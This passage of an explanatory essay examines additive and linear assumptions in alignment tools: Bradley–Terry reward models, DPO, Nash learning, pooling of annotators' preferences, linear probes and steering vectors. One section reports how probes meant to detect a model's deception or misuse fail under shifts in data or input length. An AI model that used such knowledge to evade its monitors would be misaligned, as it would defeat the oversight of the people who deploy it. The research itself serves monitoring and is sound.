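# Linear and additive assumptions in AI alignment tools

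## Linear and additive assumptions, and how to test what depends on them

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to check whether they do. Some of its most common tools add quantities together or fit a straight line at some step. Developers turn people's choices into scores and combine several scores into one. Researchers detect a concept inside a neural network by taking a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, change the network's behaviour by adding a vector to those numbers, or divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Human preferences and neural networks may not be that simple, so it is reasonable to suspect the simplification when a tool fails. But the tool may have failed because the training data was too narrow or the people who supplied the choices disagreed with one another, in which case a more elaborate formula would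 have failed too.

### Linear, additive, interaction

In the function f(x, y) = 2x + 3y, starting from x = y = 0, raising x to 1 adds 2 to the result and raising y to 1 adds 3. Raising both adds 5, the sum of the two effects. A quantity is additive when it is a sum of separate contributions like these, each unaffected by the others. This function is also linear, which is a stronger property because doubling an input must also double its contribution. The function x² + y² is additive but not linear, because doubling x quadruples its contribution.

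Adding a product term gives f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + 4xy. Raising x alone from 0 to 1 still adds 2, and raising y alone from 0 to 1 still adds 3, but raising both adds 9. The interaction is the difference between this joint effect and the sum of the separate effects, which here is 9 − 5 = 4. When there is an interaction, the effect of x depends on y. In this example, it is 2 when y is 0 and 6 when y is 1.

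Whether an interaction exists also depends on the scale of measurement. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) describes an invented disease with a baseline risk of 4%. Factor A alone raises the risk to 8%, and factor B alone raises it to 12%. If the increases add, people with both factors should have a risk of 16%. If the factors multiply (A doubles the risk and B triples it), the risk should be 24%. An observed risk of 20% is higher than expected on the additive scale but lower than expected on the multiplicative scale.

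Real data can behave the same way. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) use figures for lung cancer in which the risk is 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The risk with both is about 3 percentage points higher than adding the separate increases would predict, but lower than multiplying the two risk ratios would predict. They also note that, in general, if both factors have any effect, they must interact on some scale. So a reader learns very little from the statement that two things interact without knowing the scale.

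### Log-odds and probability

For reward models and many probes, the scale is log-odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% about 2, and 98% about 4. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts log-odds back into a probability. Its graph is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Log-odds can take any value, so a modeller can add any contributions together and still get a probability between 0 and 1. Logistic regression does this, and UCLA OARC's *deciphering interactions in logistic regression* describes it as a linear model in log-odds.

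Effects that add in log-odds generally don't add in probability, because the same change in log-odds changes the probability more in the middle of the S-shaped curve that relates the two than near its ends. For example, two factors that each add 2 to the log-odds, with no interaction on that scale, can still interact in probability.

| Starting probability | With one factor | With both | Separate gains, summed | Joint gain | Interaction in probability |
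|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 11.9% | 50.0% | 20.2 points | 48.2 points | +28.0 points |
| 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 76.2 points | 48.2 points | −28.0 points |

The two factors seem to reinforce each other in the first row and interfere with each other in the second, but the rows differ only in their starting point. Finding an interaction in percentages therefore does not refute a model that is additive in log-odds.

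### Activations, the residual stream and RLHF

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately. The vector computed for a token at a given layer is called an activation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists the activation length for several models, including 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

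Each layer in a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers, and calls this structure "deeply linear". This structure does not guarantee that linear tools suit the network.

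The residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, but this does not make the network's response to an added vector linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that "linear" needs a stated reference ("linear with respect to what?"), because the layer outputs depend on one another. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10, the activation at layer 20 does not simply shift by that vector, since every layer in between applies non-linear functions to a changed input. The note also points out that one can write a network without a residual stream as a sum in the same trivial sense. It does not deny that adding vectors often works, but argues that researchers should judge such methods by their results and stop citing the architecture as a reason to expect them to work.

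Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests. They then collect people's choices between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This last step usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the language model's distribution over responses (its policy) moves away from where it started. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect and, as Liu and colleagues explain, training without it can exploit the score's weaknesses. RLHF made ChatGPT possible, and by Lambert's account it is now one stage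 of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Five tools

The additive step takes a different form in each of these tools.

- A Bradley–Terry reward model is the usual reward model in RLHF. It treats the log-odds that a person prefers one response to another as the difference between the two responses' scores.
- A weighted sum of rewards, the most common form of scalarization, turns several scores (for helpfulness and harmlessness, say) into the one number that training raises.
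- A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. Researchers use probes to detect, for example, whether a model is lying.
- A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make it more truthful.
- A Shapley attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for an output. The share is the input's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the inputs.

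### A claim about the world, a claim about the model, or a limit on the summary

These tools differ in what they assume. The Bradley–Terry model makes the empirical claim that every response has a score, and that differences in score give the log-odds of people's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) names two ways people violate this. Their preferences can run in a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce because A would have to score higher than itself. Different annotators can also want different things. A reward model will still produce scores in both cases, but even a larger network cannot produce scores that fit the claim, because none exist. A weighted sum of rewards also makes an empirical claim if developers take it to express what people value. It then implies that a given loss of harmlessness is always worth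 the same gain in helpfulness, however much of either there already is.

Probes and steering vectors draw on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that this hypothesis becomes testable only when someone specifies the model, the place in the network, the concept and the data. They also separate two questions that the literature tends to conflate: whether a linear readout can recover the concept from the activations, and whether the network uses that representation to produce its output. A monitor built on a probe can work if only the first is true, while steering depends on how the rest of the network responds to the changed activations.

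Shapley attribution does not assume that the function it explains is linear or additive. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes "no structural assumption" about the function, which may be a deep network or a collection of decision trees. The attribution itself is additive, because it assigns one number to each input and the numbers sum to the function's output minus a baseline. For f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + 4xy at x = y = 1, with a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 4 and 5. The purely additive function 4x + 5y has the same values, but setting x to 0 lowers the output by 6 in the first function and by 4 in the second. Both attributions are correct by the Shapley definition, but a reader who uses them to predict the effect of setting x to 0 will be wrong about the first function.

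Different evidence bears on each of these. Preference cycles count against the claim about people. If a network represents a concept as a circle, as some do with the days of the week, that counts against the claim about the model, at least for that concept. Discoveries about a network could show how much an additive summary leaves out, but they could not make the summary false.

### Three questions for every tool

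Where does the assumption enter, which conclusions need it, and does relaxing it remove the documented failure?

Conclusions can differ greatly in how much they depend on the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues ask which results would fail if the hypothesis were false for some model, layer and concept. Theorems that assume it would no longer hold there. Experimental results would still hold as observations about the models and data tested, but the argument for choosing a linear method would be weaker. For example, a probe that separates lies from honest answers on a test set does so whether or not the network stores honesty as a direction. Only the stronger claim, that the researcher has found the model's representation of honesty, depends on the hypothesis.

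A linear tool can fail for reasons other than its linearity. A fair test of whether linearity is to blame replaces the additive step with something more flexible, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the results improve. It also helps to run a second test that keeps the additive step and changes something else.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared linear and quadratic probes for detecting deception in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained the probes on activations from Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, using labelled honest and deceptive responses, then tested them on four different sets of lies. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random lie above a random honest response, where 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe averaged 0.47. The quadratic probe, which also uses products of pairs of activation values, averaged 0.42, so allowing for interactions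 did not help.

They also asked the model a follow-up question ("Was your last response deceptive?") and trained linear probes on the resulting activations. These probes averaged 0.41 when the training data came from elsewhere, and 0.93 when the researchers trained on one half of each test set and scored the other half. The training data looks like the main cause of the failure, since it changed while the probe stayed linear. However, the 0.93 comes from a separate probe for each test set, so it does not establish that any single direction would work for all four. A quadratic probe also has more weights to fit, so some of its shortfall could be overfitting.

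Linearity causes some probe failures but not others. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes a limit of each kind in probes for demographic information. One limit comes from texts that contain no demographic clue. If only 30% of texts contain a clue, then neither text has one in 49% of the pairs that AUROC compares, and the probe can only guess. Even a perfect detector, linear or not, cannot score above about 0.76. The other limit comes from curvature. If the activations lie on a sphere, a linear probe can use only the straight-line distance between two groups, which cannot exceed the sphere's diameter, however far apart the groups are along the surface. Hai and Li's comparison with non-linear probes confirmed that this second limit is specific to linear ones.

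In deployed systems, probe failures can have more than one cause. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the probes that Google uses to detect misuse of its Gemini models. Existing designs performed poorly when inputs went from short to long. New probe architectures addressed the length problem, but broad generalization also required diverse training data.

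## How Bradley–Terry reward models turn comparisons into scores

RLHF needs a number for every response, but annotators supply only choices between two responses at a time. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gets from one to the other. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, so a lead of 2 in score means a win rate of 88%. The additive step is the subtraction. On the log-odds scale A contributes r(A), B contributes −r(B), and there is no interaction between them, so whatever makes A attractive counts for the same amount against every opponent.

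### Where the formula comes from

The usual derivation assumes that each response has a fixed utility u for the annotator, who perceives that utility plus a random error each time and picks whichever response seems better. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the standard assumption that the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is σ. The annotator picks response A over response B when B's error exceeds A's by less than u(A) − u(B), which happens with probability σ((u(A) − u(B))/τ), where τ is the size of the noise. Setting τ to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

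In this derivation, a score gap measures a difference in utility relative to the noise, so a large difference judged by careless annotators can produce the same gap as a small difference judged by careful ones.

### Fitting the scores

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a small extra layer on top. The language model turns a prompt and a response into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents them), and the extra layer turns the embedding into a score. For each comparison, the training loss is

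−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The loss is 0.13 when the winner's score is 2 higher than the loser's, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the winner's score is 2 lower. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons. If annotators choose A over B 75% of the time, the average loss for that pair is lowest when A's score is log 3, or about 1.10, higher than B's. Applying σ to that gap gives back 75%.

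If the choices follow the model, this procedure recovers the true scores given enough data, according to the statistical work that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews. If they don't, it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, 2026), but the scores alone don't show how close that model is.

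Comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant, because adding 5 to every score leaves the differences unchanged. Statisticians remove the ambiguity by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. In a reward model, the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. If a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 1, we can't conclude from the comparisons that the first is the better answer.

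### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular alternative to RLHF that trains the language model on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. As Raheja and Pochhi set out, it starts from the fact that reward maximization with a KL penalty has an exact solution. The best policy takes the probability that the starting policy gave each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Here β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

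r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the trained policy and π_ref the starting one. Z depends only on the prompt, so it is exactly the kind of constant that comparisons cannot determine, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the language model's own probabilities.

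DPO therefore removes the reward model but keeps the assumption that every response has a score. If people's preferences form a cycle, DPO cannot fit them either.

### Log-odds must add along a chain

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. Under Bradley–Terry the log-odds add, so the odds multiply to 9 to 1, and A must beat C 90% of the time.

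A ranking alone requires much less, and Okahara and colleagues list three weaker conditions. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. The moderate version requires at least the lower of the two win rates along the chain, and the strong version at least the higher, so in this example both require at least 75%. Only the additive model predicts an exact win rate, and people's choices can contradict it without forming a cycle. If A beats C 80% of the time, all three weaker conditions hold but the Bradley–Terry model doesn't. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit is as follows.

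| Pair | Annotators' choices | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 70% |
| B over C | 75% | 70% |
| A over C | 80% | 85% |

The fitted scores rank the responses correctly but misstate every win rate by about five points. They also depend on which pairs annotators compared. If nobody had compared A with C, the fit would have matched both 75% figures exactly and predicted 90% for the missing pair. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a learned reward depends on the distribution of responses in its training comparisons. This matters when developers run several rounds of RLHF, since each round changes the responses that annotators compare.

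### A cycle that no scores can fit

Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each of these win rates has log-odds of log 2, so the three sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But for any scores at all,

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

So if the log-odds around a cycle of three responses do not sum to zero, no set of scores can reproduce all three win rates. This test also detects the milder failure in the table above, where the sum is 1.10 + 1.10 − 1.39 = 0.81.

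A Bradley–Terry model fits the 2/3 cycle best by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is then log 2, or 0.693 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that predicted the true win rates would have a loss of 0.637. The difference, about 0.057, is the entire improvement possible over a model that has never seen the data and predicts 50% for every pair. If each response beat the next 90% of the time, equal scores would still be the best fit, but the excess loss would be 0.37 nats. For the non-cyclic failure in the table, the excess is only about 0.006 nats.

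### What the embedding discards and what no score can fit

A reward model can also fit badly because its embedding gives two different responses the same representation, and therefore the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss splits exactly into two parts. The first is the loss from merging responses that people distinguish. The second is the mismatch between the win rates after this merging and the closest probabilities that the fitted scores produce. A better embedding can reduce the first part, but the second remains above zero whenever the cycle sums are not zero, even if the scores are fitted perfectly.

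The 2/3 cycle illustrates this. An embedding that merges two of the three responses hides the cycle, and one that separates all three exposes it. The total loss is 0.057 nats in both cases, but it is all embedding loss with the coarse embedding and all agreement cost with the fine one.

Their theory says that as embeddings become richer, a lower bound on the first part falls while a lower bound on the second rises. They tested this on three datasets of human preferences: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (choices between chatbot dialogues). In all three, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, which they take as evidence that a richer representation can hurt.

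That last conclusion needs care, because if each larger embedding keeps everything in the smaller one, as their theory assumes, it can produce any scores the smaller one can. The best achievable total on the same data therefore cannot rise as the embedding grows. An intermediate minimum must come from something other than the scalar score, such as scores that gradient descent has not fully fitted. In the DPO runs, the researchers held the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of merged responses, so those scores were not the best available at each size. The rising agreement cost is more informative, because it shows that the pooled preferences in these datasets depart from Bradley–Terry once the model can tell the items apart. In Jester and Sushi, any cycles in the pooled preferences must come from combining different people, since one person's ratings or ranking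 cannot contain a cycle.

### How often real choices form cycles

A count of cycles means little without knowing how many would occur by chance. If coin flips decided the three comparisons among three items, the result would be a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Even data that follow Bradley–Terry perfectly will contain some cycles by chance, especially among closely matched items.

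The evidence on human judgements is mostly indirect. Okahara and colleagues cite studies going back to Amos Tversky's in 1969 that found intransitive choices, and Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long studied whether individuals really have such preferences. The losses in agreement in Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench concern groups of people. None of these results gives the rate at which people comparing chatbot responses produce cycles, the figure that would matter most for RLHF.

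Developers often use a language model as the judge instead. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that cycles in these judgements are common, vary with the model and the task, and get worse with weaker judges. The experiments by Munos and colleagues allow a check on the additive prediction itself. They had Google's PaLM 2 Large compare summaries from policies trained in different ways:

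- It preferred the RLHF policy to one called "best response" 85.2% of the time, and "best response" to the starting policy 94.3% of the time. Adding the log-odds predicts 99.0% for RLHF over the starting policy, and the judge's actual rate was 99.0%.
- It preferred one of the Nash-trained policies to RLHF 59.8% of the time. Combined with RLHF's 85.2% against "best response", this predicts 89.5% for the Nash-trained policy against "best response". The actual rate was 83.7%.

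The same results contain a cycle, with win rates of 50.1%, 51.1% and 50.1%. Policies that were actually tied could easily produce these rates by chance. The rates are averages over many prompts, so they do not rule out stronger cycles among responses to a single prompt.

A third body of evidence comes from language models' own preferences. In Jee and Shaw (2026), *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, eight models each made 20,000 choices between pairs drawn from 200 films. Cycles made up 3.8% to 12.7% of the film triples, depending on the model. Choices simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry scores had more cycles, at 16.1% to 19.9%. The models were more consistent than Bradley–Terry predicts, probably in part because Jee and Shaw set them to always give their most probable answer, which removes most of the randomness that the formula includes. A single score per film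 worked well for ranking the films. The fitted scores predicted 69% to 83% of choices on pairs not used in the fitting, which was 82% to 90% of the best accuracy possible given how consistently each model repeated its answers.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found less support for single-score models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight language models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, repeating each question with different wordings and in both orders. They then tested for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that any statistical model with one score per item and independent noise must satisfy. The violations were larger than such a model could explain (p < 0.01), even within a single wording and order. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose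 to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

A model that mixes several orderings, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, often predicted the held-out choices better, but the number of orderings it needed varied widely. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one on three of the four tasks and about three on jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five on the moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas and got 2.6 orderings, but that figure combines answers from many people, so it can't be used to tell whether any one person was inconsistent.

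Both results can be right. Jee and Shaw also checked the moderate and strong versions of transitivity and found the same pattern as with cycles, but they used different models and items from Chawla and colleagues. They also collected only 20,000 choices per model, about one for each possible pair of films, whereas Chawla and colleagues collected repeated answers to every pair. With many repeated answers, a significance test can detect departures from transitivity that are too small to change a ranking.

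### Replacing the score with a vector

One way to allow cyclic preferences is to give the reward model both responses at once and train it to predict which one is preferred. This imposes no structure on the preferences, but comparing every pair among K responses takes on the order of K² model runs, while Bradley–Terry needs only K.

The General Preference Model, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids that cost by giving each response a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version the vectors have two numbers, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, and the log-odds that A wins are

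s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B flips the sign, so the two win probabilities sum to one. This property is called skew-symmetry. If every response has 1 as its second number, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, the score difference used in Bradley–Terry. Without that restriction, three vectors spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle in which each beats the next. Larger versions add several such terms, and with enough dimensions they can reproduce any pattern of pairwise preferences.

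Zhang and colleagues tested this on cycles built from an existing preference dataset. Their model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry. Any strict ranking must get at least one of the three choices in a cycle wrong, so Bradley–Terry could get at most 67% right.

On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter language model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Bradley–Terry remained slightly ahead on reasoning with the larger model. Cycles probably don't explain these gains, because RewardBench consists largely of separate pairs with a fixed winner, and a single score could in principle get all of them right. The extra dimensions may instead make the model easier to train.

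The two kinds of reward model gave mixed results when used to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. After three rounds, the General Preference Model led to higher win rates against GPT-4 Turbo in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. But the responses were also 17% to 65% longer, and after a correction for length its win rates were lower in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The vectors seem to have partly captured a preference for longer responses.

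The vectors also make it harder to represent a response that is simply better than the rest. In two dimensions, A beats B only if B lies within the half-circle anticlockwise from A. Three evenly spaced vectors never fit inside a half-circle, so no fourth vector can beat all of them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions help but that, for any fixed number, some cycle exists that leaves no room for an overall winner. Their solution is to add the two models together:

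s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + (a skew-symmetric term).

A response with a high enough r can then beat every response in the cycle. The reported improvements over both earlier models on RewardBench 2 include a 1.23% gain with a 2-billion-parameter model. As with the original benchmark, an improvement that small is weak evidence that cycles were limiting reward models.

### Nash learning from human feedback

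Munos and colleagues replace scores with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would choose. They then look for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, with two policies as the players and the win rate as the payoff.

In the 2/3 cycle, a policy that always gives the same response loses two thirds of the time to the response that beats it. A policy that gives each of the three responses equally often wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so it is the equilibrium. To find such a policy for a language model, the Nash-MD algorithm repeatedly compares the current policy's responses with those of an opponent that blends the current policy with the starting one. The preference model's output is the reward for each update. In a simplified setting, Nash-MD provably converges to the equilibrium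 of a game that includes a KL penalty.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" argues that Nash learning represents varied preferences better. In its example, three groups of people with different tastes together produce the 2/3 cycle. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, one response gets a slightly higher Bradley–Terry score, and a policy that maximizes the score will give that response every time. If the group becomes slightly larger, the policy switches entirely to another response, while the Nash equilibrium changes only slightly. But Bradley–Terry does not cause this switch by itself, because the policy must also maximize the score without a KL penalty. Under the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, which DPO uses, nearly equal scores leave the policy close to where it started.

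Nash learning requires extra computation because training has to generate an opponent's responses and run a model on pairs. Munos and colleagues found that their judge preferred some Nash-trained policies to the RLHF one, but they state that the experiment does not establish superiority, since the two methods relied on different learned models. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that preparing for the worst possible opponent is pessimistic and may not be the right goal for a language model. They also prove that when the log-odds are additive, Nash learning with a KL penalty gives the same policy as RLHF. When the log-odds are close to additive, the two policies are close. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile therefore depends on how far real preferences are from additive, which nobody has measured well for people.

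### Conclusions that need the model and conclusions that need a ranking

Treating a score gap as the strength of a preference requires the full Bradley–Terry model. RLHF does this whenever it weighs reward against the KL penalty, because the optimal policy multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(gap/β). In the example where A beats B 75% of the time but the best fit implies 70%, the true log-odds are 1.10 and the fitted gap is 0.86. With β at 0.1, the true log-odds would multiply A's odds over B by about 59,000, and the fitted gap would multiply them by about 5,300. Either way the policy strongly favours A, but with many responses and smaller gaps, errors like this change how often the policy gives each response.

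Bradley–Terry also implies that people would choose the top-scoring response over any other, though a ranking is enough to support this claim. The claim fails when there is a cycle at the top, as in the 2/3 example. Whichever response a developer picks there, most people would prefer one of the others.

Other uses need only the order of the scores to be right. The size of the gaps doesn't matter when a developer samples sixteen responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, discards the worst tenth of a dataset, or runs a benchmark that checks which of two responses scores higher. For these purposes, the film results are reassuring about language models' own choices, and a reward model can get every win rate wrong without doing any harm, as long as it ranks the responses correctly.

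## How one reward model pools people who disagree

Whether a reward model ranks responses correctly depends on whose preferences count. Developers usually pool choices from many annotators and train the model without an input that identifies who made each choice. The Bradley–Terry model then treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a single set of scores.

### A mixture of Bradley–Terry choosers

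Suppose every annotator follows Bradley–Terry exactly and scores A two points above C. Half of them score B level with C, and the other half score B level with A.

In the pooled data, A beats B 69.0% of the time, which is the average of 88.1% and 50%, and B beats C at the same rate. Each of these rates corresponds to log-odds of 0.80, so Bradley–Terry predicts log-odds of 1.60 for A against C, or 83.3%. The true log-odds are 2, or 88.1%. The prediction is too low because pooling averages probabilities while Bradley–Terry adds log-odds, and converting an average probability to log-odds does not generally give the average of the log-odds.

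Pooled choices can still fit the formula in special cases. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, they fit if and only if the same win rates could come from drawing the winning and losing responses independently, each from its own distribution. Developers can meet this condition by generating the comparisons themselves, with one model writing good responses and another writing bad ones. There is no particular reason to expect choices from people who disagree to meet it.

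### When the pool ranks against the average

Even a reward model that fits the pooled choices well can favor the option with lower average utility. Suppose 90% of users prefer A to B by 0.4 in log-odds, and 10% prefer B to A by 10. The majority choose A 59.9% of the time and the minority almost never do, so A is chosen in about 54% of all comparisons (0.9 × 59.9%) and the reward model ranks it first. But if we take the log-odds as utilities, users prefer B by 0.64 on average, because 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.64.

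The minority can add at most ten percentage points to B's win rate, however strongly it prefers B. If it preferred B by only 3, the pooled rate for A would be 54.4% and average utility would favour A by 0.06. If it preferred B by 10, average utility would favour B, but the pooled rate for A would fall by only half a percentage point.

Bradley–Terry fits this case perfectly because there is only one win rate, which a score gap of 0.16 reproduces. A preference model that looks at both responses together would learn the same 54%, and Nash learning without a KL penalty would also choose A. So the additive scores don't cause the reversal. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives the general reason. Single comparisons from many users reveal the average of σ(gap), while average utility depends on the average gap, and the two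 can imply opposite rankings.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example with higher stakes. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits most users but does serious harm to the students who need the grant.

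They prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data, because different populations can produce identical choices. They also prove that the fitted ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, given a mild condition on the distribution's shape. In the Pell Grant case the distribution is not the same for every response, because people disagree much more about the grant than about other content.

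### The Borda count

Under certain conditions, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting method from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. In a Borda count, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate receives a point for every candidate below it on each ballot. For pairwise choices, Siththaranjan and colleagues define a response's Borda count as the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses. They prove that Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts, provided that annotators compare all pairs equally often, data is unlimited and the model can give each response any score.

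*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank responses by Borda count. At the best fit, no small change to a response's score can lower the loss, so the response's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. The average predicted win rate rises with the score, so a response with a higher actual win rate, and therefore a higher Borda count, must have a higher score.

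The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 40% prefer B to A, and everyone always chooses the response they prefer. With only these two responses, A scores higher. Adding C, a slightly worse paraphrase of B, puts B ahead, because the majority ranks the three A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
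|---|---|---|
| A | 60% and 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% and 100% | 0.70 |
| C | 40% and 0% | 0.20 |

B now scores highest, although most people prefer A to both alternatives and nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues argue that this sensitivity to near-duplicates matters especially for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. They also note that many developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win and would rank A first again in this example.

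Compared with other rules, the Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others reject. That could make a chatbot bland, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues make a similar point about average utility, warning that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

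They also tested pooling on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then measured how often each model scored a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt (a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards) above a safe response.

| Training data and method | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
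|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. The improvement came from judging each response by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalizes responses that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. Predicting the range did not help by itself. The disagreement in this dataset comes from two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm is caused by ordinary differences between annotators.

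### Distortion: the worst-case cost of pooling

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much pooling can reduce average utility. In their model, every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β sets how reliably choices follow utilities, unlike the β in DPO, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method's policy achieves, in the worst case over populations, so a distortion of 1 means no loss.

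The 90/10 example fits this model with β = 10. Majority users get a utility of 0.04 from A and 0 from B, while minority users get 0 from A and 1 from B. Always giving A yields an average utility of 0.036, while always giving B yields 0.1, which is 2.8 times as much.

The loss comes from the curve in σ. If the probability of a choice were a straight-line function of the utilities, the average win rate would be the same function of the average utilities, and pooled win rates would identify the best response. Since σ is curved, Gölz and colleagues can only enclose it between two straight lines. The ratio of the lines' slopes is

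(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

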